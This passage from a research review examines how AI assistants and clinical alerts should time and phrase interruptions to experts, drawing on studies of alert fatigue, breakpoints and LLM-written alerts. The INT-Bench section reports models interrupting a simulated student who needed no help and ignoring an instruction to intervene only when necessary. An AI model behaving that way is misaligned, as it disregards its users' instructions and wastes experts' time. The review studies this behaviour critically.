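At the two non-teaching hospitals, which treated 765 of the patients, 15.6% of those in the alert group died within 14 days, compared with 8.6% of those without alerts. Taken alone, a difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.003), and the death rate in the group without alerts matched the hospitals' rate from two years earlier. But the trial was designed to compare individual hospitals, and Wilson and colleagues grouped them into teaching and non-teaching only after seeing the results. At the four teaching hospitals, deaths were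 slightly less common with alerts, though that difference could well be due to chance. Wilson and colleagues looked for a cause, including extra fluids and the number of other alerts, but found none, and they regard the result as a hypothesis for further study. It is still enough to reject the assumption that an informational pop-up can do no harm, an assumption that was one reason the trial could go ahead without patients' consent.

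The trial compared showing a pop-up with showing no visible alert, so it can't show whether a passive alert would have done better. The content may have mattered more than the form, as the pop-up linked to a list of tests but gave no advice about the particular patient. *EHR alerts flag acute kidney injury and avert progression* (Zoler, 2022) describes a later trial by Wilson's group with more than 5,000 patients, all taking a drug that could worsen their kidney injury. Alerts about those drugs led clinicians to stop more of them, and outcomes improved in one subgroup. An assistant that interrupts an expert should at least suggest a specific action.

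### When the software blocks an order

*Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) notes that earlier drug-interaction alerts had only modest results because clinicians seldom responded. A hard stop is the most forceful way to get a response. The same group began testing a nearly absolute hard stop at two Philadelphia hospitals in August 2006. Strom and Schinnar's *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (2011) summarises the trial.

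The alert concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that makes bleeding much more likely in patients on warfarin. When a clinician ordered one for a patient already taking the other, the software blocked the order. The clinician could override the block by phoning the pharmacy or stating that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. The researchers randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians to this system or to the usual practice, in which a pharmacist phoned to warn them.

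Clinicians dropped the order, meaning they did not re-enter it within ten minutes, after 57% of the 194 hard stops, compared with 13.5% of the 148 times the alert would have appeared in the control group. The effect was largest in the first three months and then declined, but the groups still differed at the end.

The block also delayed or prevented needed treatment for four of the 52 patients whose orders triggered a hard stop. One received the antibiotic three days late, and another, who was critically ill, did not get it as protection against infection. The other two went without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three days. The ethics board had originally questioned whether it was ethical to deny the control group the alert. Although the four patients' records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused, the board considered the delays serious enough to end the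 trial early.

Strom and Schinnar say it is unclear whether the harm outweighed the benefit, because nobody had worked out how many bleeds the alert prevented. One clear problem was that the software recognised only one good reason for the combination, so clinicians with any other had to make a phone call. An assistant that reads the whole record might recognise more exceptions, but it could also misread one and block the right treatment. Hard stops make sense for actions that are almost never right, such as a tenfold overdose, but only if experts can get an exception quickly.

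### False alerts that take a glance to dismiss

During colonoscopy, AI software draws boxes around possible polyps on the video the doctor is watching. This makes the boxes conspicuous, but they don't stop the examination. A doctor can often see at once that a box surrounds a fold or a bubble, and moves on without clicking anything. If each false box takes one second to dismiss, the 27 or so per colonoscopy mentioned earlier take less than half a minute. If they were pop-ups that took one minute each, they would take nearly half an hour.

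The boxes don't suit some doctors, including most of the late-career doctors whom Barkun and colleagues interviewed, and making false alerts less time-consuming doesn't address the possible loss of vigilance. But the example shows that a count of false alerts is of little use without knowing how much time each one takes. The software saves time by putting the alert next to the evidence.

Copenhagen's dispatchers had no such evidence to look at. An assistant that reads text can often show it, for example by quoting the dated line from the clinic letter next to the metoclopramide order.

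### Making an assistant's work visible

A more prominent assistant can sometimes be easier to work with. In *Assistance or Disruption?* (Pu, Xia and colleagues, 2025), 18 computer science students wrote three small programs, using a different version of a GPT-4-based assistant for each program. One version only answered requests. Another, CodeGhost, also sent messages and edited the code unasked, but didn't show where it was working. The full version, Codellaborator, offered the same unasked help and added a visible cursor, a bubble showing its current status, and conversations attached to particular lines of code.

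| | Requests only | CodeGhost | Codellaborator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to take in each response | 34.5 s | 19.8 s | 18.7 s |
| Sense of disruption (1 to 7) | 1.6 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| Awareness of what the AI was doing (1 to 7) | 6.6 | 4.2 | 5.4 |

Students took in each response much faster with the two versions that offered help unasked, but they didn't finish significantly sooner. They also found both versions more disruptive. The assistants volunteered help 398 times, and students used it in 53% of cases, ignored or missed it in 35%, and found it disruptive in 12%.

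Pu and colleagues conclude that the visible cursor and attached conversations reduced the disruption. The ratings are consistent with this, but the difference between 4.6 and 3.8 could easily be chance. The study also can't separate the effect of the cursor from that of the conversations. Eight students said that seeing the AI at work helped them follow it, while four found its presence distracting.

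Half the students came to rely on the AI to write code while they reviewed it. Some said they understood the program less well or felt less in control of it, and one described "fighting against the AI". These concerns come from interviews, not from a test of what the students understood. Experienced programmers with newer models might respond differently, since they are better at reviewing code but also have larger programs to keep in mind.

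Students wanted the assistant to be more noticeable when it was doing something more significant. One thought a red underline would be enough for a corrected syntax error, but students expected a clear sign when the assistant was changing their code. This adds usefully to the cockpit scheme, because an assistant can act as well as advise. If it changes an expert's work quietly, the expert may later build on a change they never saw. An edit that affects what the program does should therefore be obvious, though a suggestion can stay in the margin.

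### Why speech is costly during a conversation

The FAA recommends speech for the most urgent cockpit warnings, partly because pilots hear it wherever they are looking and partly because it gives their eyes less to do. But a dispatcher on a call or a clinician with a patient is already busy listening.

An expert can leave a written note until a pause, then skim it or read it twice, but has to follow speech as it is spoken. At 150 words a minute, a 15-word warning takes six seconds, and the dispatcher may miss whatever the caller says during that time. This fits Latorella's finding that spoken instructions caused the most errors when pilots were already listening. Cockpit systems avoid overlapping speech by playing one alert at a time, but an assistant can't make a frightened caller wait until it has finished. If the assistant waits for the caller to stop, its advice may come too late.

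In a consultation, the patient may hear the assistant too. A spoken warning about Parkinson's disease could alarm a patient who doesn't have it, and the physician would have to deal with the patient's alarm as well as the alert. An earpiece keeps the warning private, but the physician still has to listen to both the patient and the assistant.

Text has a drawback too, since the same pilots were slow to act on text that arrived while they were listening, and a delay like that matters in a cardiac arrest. A short tone or vibration could draw the dispatcher's eyes to a few words on the screen without covering much of what the caller says. This follows the FAA's practice of using two senses for urgent alerts, though none of these studies tested it on emergency calls. Speaking in full sentences is easier to justify when the expert must act within seconds and can't look at a screen, such as when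 a clinician has turned away to treat a patient.

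## Choosing the moment to speak

A pop-up is more disruptive to a physician who is halfway through working out a dose than to one who has just finished. Much of the research on timing is about whether software should hold its messages until the next breakpoint, a natural boundary between two steps of a task.

### Why interruptions cost less at breakpoints

The idea of a breakpoint comes from psychology experiments in which people watched recordings of everyday activities, such as making a bed, and marked where one action ended and the next began. They largely agreed with one another. Iqbal and Bailey's *Oasis* (2010) distinguishes three sizes of breakpoint in computer work. The last column gives rough equivalents in a physician's work.

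| Breakpoint | Programming | Prescribing |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse | Leaving the program to use a media player | Finishing with one patient |
| Medium | Moving from one source file to another | Finishing the history and turning to the orders |
| Fine | Stopping editing to compile the code | Completing one order |

The usual explanation is that people no longer need to remember a step's details once they finish it, so their mental effort drops briefly before the next step begins.

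Bailey and Konstan (2006), in *On the need for attention-aware systems*, tested the timing of interruptions with 50 people who did tasks of about 30 seconds each, such as adding four numbers or answering questions about a passage. Half the people were interrupted during tasks and half between them. In each interruption, which lasted about 20 seconds, they chose a headline for a news story or decided whether to trade some shares. Those interrupted mid-task took 3% to 27% longer to complete the tasks, made twice as many errors and reported 31% to 106% more annoyance. Software could have avoided these effects by waiting less than half a minute for the task to end.

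The effect on speed is less certain in longer tasks. In *If Not Now, When?* (Adamczyk and Bailey, 2004), 25 people marked the breakpoints in recordings of three computer tasks. Sixteen students then edited documents, summarised videos and searched the web while an experimenter sent full-screen pop-ups at the moments predicted to be best or worst, or at random. Students were 56% more annoyed at the worst moments than at the best, and rated the software as 43% more respectful of their work at the best moments. But timing had no significant effect on how long the tasks took or how quickly students resumed them. The software recorded times only to the nearest second, so it could have missed small delays. Some of the annoyance also came from the pop-up covering the video, because the worst moment in the video task was while the video was playing.

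An interruption at a breakpoint is still disruptive if the expert has to remember what comes next. In the UNRAVEL experiment, the interruptions came between steps, and students still lost their place. Just after a physician completes an order is a better moment than the middle of a dose calculation, but a physician with three more orders in mind may forget one. Cutrell, Czerwinski and Horvitz found that people searching a list were more likely to forget what they were looking for if an instant message arrived early in the search rather than late.

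The subject of the message matters too. *Effects of Instant Messaging Interruptions on Computing Tasks* (2000) reports that people took longer to deal with irrelevant messages than with relevant ones, and longer to resume their task afterwards. Latorella found no such difference among pilots. The evidence is therefore mixed, but it somewhat supports the idea that a warning about the order on the screen disrupts less than an unrelated one. Iqbal and Bailey suggest showing relevant messages at the next fine breakpoint, while the task is still in mind, and holding messages of general interest until a coarse one.

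In the early experiments, a person decided when a breakpoint had arrived. Oasis automated this by comparing the last 30 seconds of mouse, keyboard and window events with patterns learned from recordings in which observers had marked the breakpoints. *Effects of Intelligent Notification Scheduling* (Iqbal and Bailey, 2007) reports that such models detected breakpoints reasonably well but distinguished their sizes poorly. Holding messages until a breakpoint still made people less frustrated.

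### Four ways to coordinate an interruption

Waiting for a breakpoint is one way to time a message. *Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People* (McFarlane, 2002) describes four, using the example of a drone operator whose software agents look for events that could affect the mission.

- **Immediate:** the agents interrupt at once, and the operator has to stop and deal with them.
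- **Negotiated:** the agents announce that they have something, and the operator decides when, or whether, to look at it.
- **Mediated:** another program receives the agents' messages and decides when to pass them on.
- **Scheduled:** the agents interrupt only at fixed times, such as every 15 minutes.

A pop-up is immediate, and an icon that a physician can open later is negotiated. Oasis is a mediator.

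McFarlane compared the four methods in an experiment where 36 people played a video game, moving stretcher-bearers to catch people jumping from a building. A task of matching coloured shapes interrupted them 80 times in four and a half minutes. The game continued while they matched shapes, but they couldn't see it. In the negotiated version, a blank matching task flashed on the screen for 0.15 seconds, and players chose when to switch to it. The mediated version held the matching tasks until few jumpers were in the air, though it let only a limited number build up. The scheduled version released the waiting tasks every 25 seconds.

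When interrupted, players caught the most jumpers if they could negotiate the interruptions. In one example from the results, a player caught 80 of 118 jumpers with no interruptions, 65 with negotiated interruptions, 46 each with immediate and mediated ones, and 39 with scheduled ones. But players completed the matching tasks soonest when the interruptions were immediate. McFarlane recommends negotiation in general, and immediate interruption where small differences in timeliness are critical.

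The game resembles a dispatcher's call in that neither can be paused. But the matching tasks were unrelated to the game, so players lost nothing in the game by putting them off. An expert who puts off a warning about the current decision may make the wrong decision before reading it. The mediator only counted the people in the air, so the result is weak evidence about how a mediator that understands the task would perform.

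Another drawback of scheduling is that interruptions can pile up. At the average rate, about seven matching tasks built up in each 25-second interval, and players had to finish them all before returning to the game. Warnings held until the end of a consultation could build up in the same way, and the New York clinicians accepted a smaller share of their reminders when they received more per visit.

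### Unrequested suggestions for professional programmers

Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, tested the timing of suggestions in real work. They added ProAIDE, a feature that suggests improvements to code quality, to JetBrains' code editor Fleet. Fifteen professional developers used it on their own projects for five days in May and June 2025. Each suggestion first appeared as a small notice, which the developer could open in a chat panel, dismiss or ignore.

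One trigger was a commit, when a developer saves a finished set of changes to the project's history. Another was an ambiguous prompt, a request to the AI that a language model classified as too vague. The third was a declined edit, when the developer had just rejected a change the AI proposed. The triggers came partly from a trial of an early version with seven other developers, one of whom said that reviewing should wait until the code feels ready. The team behind the assistant in Nairobi clinics also had to search for the right trigger.

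ProAIDE intervened 229 times. Developers opened 52% of the 155 suggestions that followed a commit and 46% of the 35 that followed an ambiguous prompt. After a declined edit, they opened 31% of 39 suggestions and dismissed 62%. One developer said the suggestions after declined edits felt "like advertisement".

This fits the research on breakpoints, since a commit marks the end of a piece of work. But the triggers differed in more than timing. After a commit, a notice in the corner of the screen offered a review of the finished changes, while the other notices appeared near the cursor. A developer who has just declined an edit may also be tired of the AI's ideas, regardless of timing. To isolate timing, the researchers would have had to offer the same suggestion at different moments.

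The sample is also small. The gap between 52% and 46% could easily be chance. The gap between 52% and 31% is harder to attribute to chance, but the interventions came from only 18 machines, so a few developers' habits could account for much of it. Active use fell from 18 machines on the first day to 8 on the fifth. Response rates stayed stable, which Kuo and colleagues take as a sign that repeated exposure didn't make the suggestions less useful. The rates may also have stayed stable because the developers who disliked the suggestions had stopped using the feature.

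Developers also took less time to interpret suggestions they hadn't requested, averaging 45.4 seconds compared with 101.4 for those they had. This doesn't show that an unrequested suggestion is quicker to understand than the same suggestion on request, because the two groups differed in content. Among the requested suggestions, 42% were example snippets that the developer had to adapt, compared with 15% of the unrequested ones, most of which were patches ready to apply. People also tend to ask for help with harder problems. In addition, interpretation time was measured from when a suggestion appeared until the developer clicked "Accept" or "Copy", so it excluded suggestions that developers read and then rejected, as well as the time they needed to get back to work.

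A developer who opens a suggestion may not find it helpful. Only 27% of the developers rated the suggestions as reliable, and one complained that the commit review summarised the changes and presented the summary as suggestions. Newer models would probably do better.

A commit is a convenient moment for an assistant to interrupt, partly because the programmer can still change the code afterwards. Signing a drug order is also a clear breakpoint for a physician, but a review that appears after it may be too late, because a nurse may already be preparing the drug.

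### Disagreement about the right moment

Even people in the same conversation often disagree about when a message should appear. *When Should AI Chime In?* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduced PITCH, a test of timing built from 35 typed group chats. Eighty-nine people, in groups of two to four, discussed research or planned a trip or event. Afterwards they wrote 384 factual messages that could have helped, such as a price or an explanation of a concept. Each group member then marked the best point for each message and the range of acceptable points, or said that it shouldn't appear at all. Because each message stayed the same, the 1,091 judgements concern only timing.

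Everyone in the group chose the same best point for only 30% of the messages, but for 77% there was at least one point that everyone found acceptable. The typical gap between the earliest and latest choices was two turns of the conversation, but for a tenth of messages it was 19 turns or more. People tended to agree when someone had asked a direct question, such as how much a bus fare costs. They disagreed when a message had more than one good use. For example, some placed a suggestion about snacks where food first came up, and others where it came up again much later.

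This suggests that an assistant should aim for an acceptable window instead of a single right moment. A test that accepts only one correct point would penalise good timing. The windows are narrow, though. A group's shared window was typically three turns long, and 23% of messages had no shared window. An assistant that speaks to a whole resuscitation team may therefore have to speak at the wrong time for someone, or send the message only to the person who needs it.

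Wang and colleagues then asked 15 language models, in 28 configurations, to place the same messages.

| | Matched someone's best point | Within someone's acceptable window | Before every window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models deciding live | 19.0% | 50.5% | 46.4% |
| Outsiders deciding live | 23.7% | 53.7% | 39.7% |
| Models shown the whole chat | 57.8% | 92.7% | Very few |

Outsiders, who had not taken part in the chats, did slightly better than the average model, though the best model configuration matched someone's best point to speak 32.8% of the time. Letting models see five turns ahead raised their average only to 22.4%. When models explained why they had spoken, 93% of their explanations cited only the message's relevance at that point. Almost none addressed whether a later moment might be better.

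The live test also makes early mistakes likely, because the model had to decide after every turn whether to speak, and its first "yes" was final. A model that wrongly says yes after 5% of turns has a 72% chance of speaking too soon when the right moment is 25 turns away. An assistant that reconsiders after every keystroke faces the same problem, so it needs a much stricter threshold than one that checks only at breakpoints. Models trained on timing may also do better than these, which had only instructions.

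The participants judged the messages knowing where the conversation went. In a live chat, the message itself could have changed what followed. The participants also judged each message separately, so their answers don't show how welcome a fifth interjection would be after four others.

### Sensing whether the expert is ready

An assistant could also try to detect from a person's behaviour or body whether they would welcome help. *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (Liu, Karoui and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 32 people answering general knowledge questions. Electrodes on two fingers measured skin conductance, which rises with stress or effort, and software tracked how often the mouse hovered or reversed direction. When either signal suggested overload, the software offered an explanation from a language model.

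Each person first answered 20 questions so that the software could learn their usual responses. After every later question, the software adjusted its threshold for offering help. For example, it became much more likely to offer help after someone answered wrongly without having been offered any. It became much less likely to do so after someone declined help and answered correctly. In two comparison conditions, it adjusted the threshold in the opposite direction or at random.

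| Threshold adjustments | Correct about whether the person needed help | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| As intended | 61% | 62% |
| Random | 48% | 55% |
| Backwards | 43% | 51% |

The intended version did better, but an assistant with 61% accuracy would still be wrong about two times in five. Better timing may not explain all of the improvement in answers, because people also accepted more help with the intended version, on about 10 of the 20 questions compared with 6 or 7 with the others. The software also knew how hard each question was and whether each answer was right. An assistant that already knew whether a physician's order was right would have little need for skin measurements.

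A deeper problem with using strain as a signal is that it can be hard to distinguish from concentration. Liu and colleagues' software spoke when it detected strain, while Horvitz's systems waited when they detected concentration. A physician who hovers over an order may be stuck, or may be close to working out the dose. An assistant needs to know what the person is struggling with, and skin conductance and mouse movement don't show that.

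Some participants began to wait for the help, and one said they "kept waiting for it" when it didn't appear. This resembles the misplaced trust in silence described earlier, except that these participants noticed the silence and found it frustrating.

Sensing also puts privacy at risk. The software stored each person's skin conductance with an ID, a question number and the time. A hospital that kept such records could see which physicians struggled, with which patients and when, and might use the records to judge performance. Participants agreed to this for an hour, but staff may find it hard to refuse an employer. Electrodes on the fingers are also impractical for someone who examines patients and washes their hands all day. Keyboard and window events are less intimate, and an assistant could discard them after 30 seconds, but even they show how fast someone works. Collecting less data can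 also make an assistant harder to evaluate. Kuo and colleagues protected developers' privacy by not collecting their code, so they couldn't measure whether the suggestions improved it.

### How long a message can wait

A message held for a breakpoint may arrive after the decision it was meant to inform. Oasis therefore lets each message carry a maximum wait, which someone has to set, and shows the message if no suitable breakpoint comes in that time. It can also decide whether to wait for a better breakpoint by checking how often one has followed within the time remaining.

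The earlier rule for when to speak can be extended to do this. Let C be the cost of interrupting now, C′ the lower cost at the next breakpoint, and q the chance that the decision comes first. Suppose a late message is useless but the expert still reads it. As before, p is the chance that the problem is real, h the chance that the expert heeds the warning, and B the benefit if both happen. Waiting is acceptable when

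C − C′ > q × p × h × B

Waiting for a better moment is worthwhile only if it saves more than the benefit it puts at risk. Suppose an interruption takes 1 minute now and 0.25 minutes at the breakpoint, so waiting saves 0.75 minutes, and physicians heed 80% of warnings about real problems.

| Chance that the problem is real | Benefit of preventing it | Wait only if the chance of being late is below |
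|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 minutes | 47% |
| 50% | 20 minutes | 9.4% |
| 50% | 200 minutes | 0.9% |

If physicians paused before the decision in 46 of 50 similar cases, q, the chance that no pause comes before the decision, is about 8%. The assistant should hold the message in the first two cases but interrupt immediately in the third. These figures are invented, but they show why using one fixed delay for every message would be a mistake.

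Waiting for a breakpoint can also make a weak warning worth showing. If an interruption there takes up 0.25 minutes of the expert's time instead of 1, the earlier 6.25% threshold falls to about 1.6%.

Some messages lose value gradually. For the laboratory result discussed earlier, each minute of delay caused a loss of 2 units, and interrupting immediately caused an average loss of 36.5. If interrupting at a breakpoint causes a loss of 5, waiting is better as long as the breakpoint comes within about 16 minutes.

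Software that controls the decision step can remove the risk of warning too late. An assistant built into the ordering system can hold the metoclopramide warning until the physician goes to sign, so q is zero. Waiting can still cause rework, because by then the physician has chosen a dose and perhaps told the patient about the drug. If changing the finished order takes 2 minutes longer than changing it at the start, waiting adds an average of p × 0.8 × 2 minutes. This is more than the 0.75 minutes that waiting saves only when p is above about 47%. The assistant should therefore warn as soon as the physician enters the drug's name if p is above that threshold, and otherwise wait until they go to sign.

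A dispatcher's call has no such step. In Copenhagen, the software recognised a cardiac arrest only about 20 seconds before dispatchers did, so waiting 15 seconds for the caller to pause would have used up most of that lead. McFarlane's results favour interrupting immediately in cases like this.

Waiting also gives experts time to catch their own mistakes, which the rule doesn't take into account. Experts often do this, as the nurses mentioned earlier did. An assistant should check a held message again just before showing it, and drop it if the physician has already changed the order.

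## What changes when a language model writes the alert

A hospital can write the metoclopramide warning as a rule or leave it to a language model. The model might warn about Parkinson's disease, mention the patient's kidneys, suggest a cheaper drug or write nothing. The table compares the two kinds of alert and shows how each difference should affect alert fatigue and over-trust when a language model replaces a rule.

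| | Rule-based alert | Generative assistant | Alert fatigue | Over-trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A fixed, written condition | Anything in the record | Could rise or fall | Higher |
| Message | A short code or stock sentence | Prose written for the case | Higher | Higher |
| Control | Staff can switch off one rule | One prompt affects every interjection | Higher | Unclear |
| Repeatability | Same input, same alert | Output can vary | Higher | Higher, unless experts notice |
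| Dialogue | None | Answers follow-up questions | Lower, if answers are quick | Could rise or fall |

The last two columns are inferences from how each property works, not measured effects.

An open-ended trigger should reduce fatigue when it lets the model withhold an alert, for example because a letter shows that a specialist has already approved the drug. It should increase fatigue when the model comments on everything. More predictably, it should increase over-trust. Physicians can learn which problems a set of rules checks for, so they can also learn when a missing alert doesn't mean an order is safe. When a language model gives no alert, they can't tell whether it evaluated a problem and dismissed it or never evaluated it.

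Prose takes longer to read than a code. At four words a second, an eight-word message takes two seconds and a 60-word explanation takes 15. At ten interjections an hour, the short messages take 20 seconds to read and the explanations take two and a half minutes. The Australian junior doctors mentioned earlier often recognised an alert from its title or layout and dismissed it at once, which is harder when the wording is new each time. Varied wording might prevent some careless dismissals, but it is also more tiring to read. The experiments on over-trust suggest that fluent reasons can also make wrong advice more persuasive.

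*A Hybrid Rule-Based and Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support System* (2026) notes that rules need continuous upkeep. But if physicians override one rule 98% of the time, the hospital can switch it off and leave the rest unchanged. When a language model writes the alerts, staff have to edit the prompt, and the edit may not work or may change other alerts too.

In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025) had an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, review the records of 277 patients in north-west England. They explained in the prompt that doctors often use two prescriptions to reach a dose that isn't available in one. The model still flagged a woman's 2.5 mg and 1.25 mg ramipril tablets as a duplication and recommended stopping the smaller one, although together they made up the intended dose of 3.75 mg. A hospital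 could regain some control by having the model label each alert with a category, then using ordinary code to block unwanted categories.

Normand and colleagues also ran the review ten times for each patient. If the model had initially flagged a patient, it did so again in 96.4% of reruns. If it had initially flagged nothing, it again flagged nothing in only 62.9% of reruns. An assistant that repeated its check three times while a physician edited an order could flag up to 75% of the patients it had not flagged at first. This variation adds alerts and makes the absence of an alert less informative than it seems.

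*Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* (Ong, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that repeated answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet were very similar in wording and meaning. This is only partly reassuring, because two reviews can share most of their text and still flag different drugs.

The clearest advantage of a language model is that it can answer follow-up questions. A physician who doubts the warning could ask for the date of the clinic letter instead of searching for it. Ong and colleagues believe that this kind of conversation could strengthen clinicians' work with AI, but they did not test it. Asking would help only if it were faster than looking. The answer also isn't an independent check, because a model that misread the letter may repeat the mistake.

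### Correct remarks that aren't worth making

A language model can add something correct to almost any order. It might point out that the last kidney test is eleven months old, that the note doesn't give a reason for the drug, or that a cheaper version exists. Requiring its alerts to be accurate therefore isn't enough to limit how often it interrupts.

Suppose an expert makes 100 decisions, two of them seriously wrong. If a perfectly accurate assistant flags both errors and also makes a correct but unimportant remark on 60 of the other decisions, only about 3% of its alerts are worth the interruption. Better models should produce fewer false alerts, but they may produce more correct but unimportant ones because they notice more, so these are likely to become the main burden.

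Even a correct remark has to be useful enough to justify the interruption. If the assistant is certain that it is right, p is 1 and the earlier rule for when to speak becomes h × B > C. With a one-minute interruption and physicians who heed 80% of warnings, the remark must save more than 1.25 minutes when heeded. If it also reduces the benefit of later alerts by two minutes, as in the earlier example of alert fatigue, it must save more than 3.75 minutes. Designers could therefore ask reviewers whether each remark was true and whether it was worth the time it took.

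Some of the model's mistakes that Normand and colleagues describe would have been reasonable remarks about a different patient. An 80-year-old woman with heart failure, kidney disease and frailty had stopped aspirin, a statin and two other kinds of heart drug nine months earlier. The model flagged each gap and recommended restarting all the drugs. The reviewing clinician considered this inappropriate for her, though it might have been good advice for someone younger.

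Letting the model reason for longer didn't solve the problem. At its highest reasoning setting, it found 62% of the issues the clinician had identified, up from 57% at medium, but the share of its flags that matched the clinician's fell from 69% to 62%. Another language model did the scoring, so these figures are approximate. The clinician was looking for clinically significant issues, so some of the unmatched flags may have been correct but minor.

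### Predicting who needs help

An assistant could avoid many unnecessary remarks if it could predict when a person would go wrong without help. Teo, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Assistants Overassist* with the INT-Bench benchmark. A small language model played a student and wrote out its reasoning on 1,500 problems in code debugging, mathematics and brain teasers. It got 43% of them right on its own.

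Four larger models then acted as teachers. They read the student's reasoning 50 characters at a time, and after each chunk they could either wait or send a message, with a limit of one message per problem. The teachers had the correct answer from the start, but had no information about whether the student would reach it.

The teachers intervened in 90% of episodes, on average after seeing 18% of the reasoning. GPT-5.2 intervened in 98% of the problems the student would have solved alone, and GPT-OSS-120B in 100%. In another condition, the teachers saw all the reasoning and learned whether the final answer was right before deciding whether and where to intervene. They intervened in 54% of those episodes, and in under 3% of the ones where the student would have succeeded.

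Teo and colleagues also had 50 people play the teacher on 30 of the brain teasers. Half read the reasoning in instalments, and half learned the outcome first.

| Results on the 30 brain teasers | Models, live | Models, told the outcome | People, live | People, told the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes with an intervention | 94% | 71% | 74% | 79% |
| Interventions when the student would have succeeded | 72% | 0% | 37% | 40% |
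| Share of the reasoning that came before the intervention | 24% | 57% | 74% | 63% |

People waited much longer than the models before stepping in. They also stepped in on some puzzles they knew the student had solved, sometimes to praise the answer and sometimes to correct a flawed step. So intervening when the student succeeds isn't always a mistake. The comparison is rough, because the student solved only six of the 30 puzzles and about half the people had no teaching experience.

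The models could stay silent when the student didn't need help, as they showed when they knew the outcome. Otherwise, they interrupted before they had evidence either way. In one puzzle, the word BEETROOT changes letter by letter into YOURSELF, and the answer is "be true to yourself". GPT-5.2 explained how to read BEETROOT aloud when the student had written only the first 50 characters of a sentence, ending mid-word. That was too little text for anyone to tell whether the student would fail.

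A real assistant can't learn the outcome in advance either, so the figure of under 3% isn't a realistic target. But the assistant can wait for more evidence, as the human teachers did, or estimate the person's usual error rate. If an assistant speaks regardless of need, its positive predictive value equals the base rate, which would be 57% for this student but only 2% for an expert who errs in 2% of decisions.

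GPT-5.2 intervened in every code debugging episode even when Teo and colleagues told it to intervene only if truly necessary. Longer instalments didn't help either, because the model intervened after the first one whatever its length. Asking a model the same question repeatedly can make an early mistake likely, but that isn't the main cause here, because the model intervened the first time it was asked.

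Not all the models behaved this way. Gemini 3 Flash intervened in only 13% of the mathematics problems that the student would have solved without help. The instructions may also have encouraged intervention, because they called for effective teaching but included no penalty for unnecessary messages. Newer models may be more selective.

The live interventions helped this student overall. They changed a wrong answer to a right one in 25.5% of the interrupted problems and a right answer to a wrong one in 5.4%. If the student would have solved about 43% of these problems without help, the interruptions corrected about 45% of the wrong answers and turned about 13% of the right ones wrong. By the criterion from the experiments on software agents, interruptions like these help only people who would otherwise fail more than about 22% of the time. Most experts fail far less often than that at routine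 decisions.

That estimate doesn't apply directly to experts, because the student was a small language model. A physician may be better at rejecting bad advice but, unlike the simulated student, can also get annoyed or stop reading. Physicians also don't usually write out their reasoning, so an assistant watching them would have less information about what they are thinking.

Some of the benchmark's criticisms of the models also matter less when the user is an expert. The models gave away the full solution in 14.2% of their live messages on the 30 brain teasers, compared with 5.4% for people, and their help didn't reliably improve the student's performance on related problems. Those are drawbacks in a tutor, but a physician who has ordered the wrong drug usually wants to know the right one.

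### A tutor that usually waited

Specific instructions may work better than a general request for restraint. In *Exploring Visual Access and Proactive AI Tutoring for Handwritten Mathematics* (Kotalwar, Borchers and colleagues, 2026), 117 adults solved calculus problems on paper under a phone camera. For 40 of them, chosen at random, GPT-5.6 Sol checked the page at regular intervals and could offer help unasked.

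The model's instructions made waiting the default and specified what evidence it needed before speaking. It could point out a clear and consequential error as soon as it saw one. If a learner seemed stuck, a pause alone wasn't enough, and the model had to see the same unresolved step in several views of the page. The software also enforced a quiet period after each message and limited the number of messages per session.

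The tutor waited after 96% of its 5,047 checks. It delivered 167 messages, 157 of them about a visible error. Learners who received messages mostly disagreed that the messages interrupted their work, rating that statement 2.5 out of 7 on average. Twelve of the 40 learners wanted the tutor to take more initiative, and 11 of those 12 had already received unrequested help.

The 96% and INT-Bench's 90% aren't directly comparable, because one is a share of checks and the other is a share of problems. Each learner attempted about 6.2 problems and received about 4.2 unrequested messages, or roughly two for every three problems. The tutor therefore spoke fairly often, though usually in response to an error it had seen. This supports telling the model what evidence justifies an interjection, but the model, learners and tasks also differed from those in INT-Bench, so the instructions may not explain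 the whole difference.

It is also unclear whether the unrequested help improved learning. Learners who received it had later test scores that did not differ detectably from those of learners whose tutor could see the page but spoke only when asked. The learners were brushing up on calculus and averaged 3.3 out of 9 on the first test. An expert would make fewer errors, so the same instructions should produce fewer messages.

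### When more suggestions become annoying

*Need Help?* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested how a more persistent assistant affects work and user satisfaction. Sixty-five university students wrote code for 20 minutes with an ordinary chat assistant and for 20 minutes with one of three versions that also made unrequested suggestions. All four assistants used GPT-4o. The suggestions appeared as one-line summaries that students could open for details.

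| Version | Increase in tests passed, compared with ordinary chat | Students who preferred it to ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions | 18% | 90% |
| Suggestions with a preview of the edited code | 12% | 80% |
| Persistent suggestions | 12% | 47% |

Chen and colleagues measured students' progress on each task by the number of automated tests their code passed. The unrequested suggestions helped in all three versions, but only about half as many students preferred the persistent version as the basic one. A company that measured only completed work would have missed this difference in preference, which matters because people may switch off an assistant that annoys them, as many late-career colonoscopists did.

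The persistent version waited 5 seconds between suggestions instead of the basic version's 20, showed five at a time instead of three, and lacked some of the guiding prompts. Students called it distracting and annoying, which suggests that frequency was at least part of the problem. But the missing prompts may also have made the suggestions worse, so the experiment can't show how much of the drop came from frequency.

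Students opened more suggestions per task with the persistent version (9.5 vs. 6.4) but copied fewer (2.1 vs. 3.1). These differences could be due to chance, but if they are real, students spent more time inspecting suggestions and got less from them.

Some of the increase in completed work may instead have come from giving the model more context, because the ordinary chat assistant couldn't see the student's code and the other versions could. An assistant that could see the code but waited for a request might have achieved much of the same increase.

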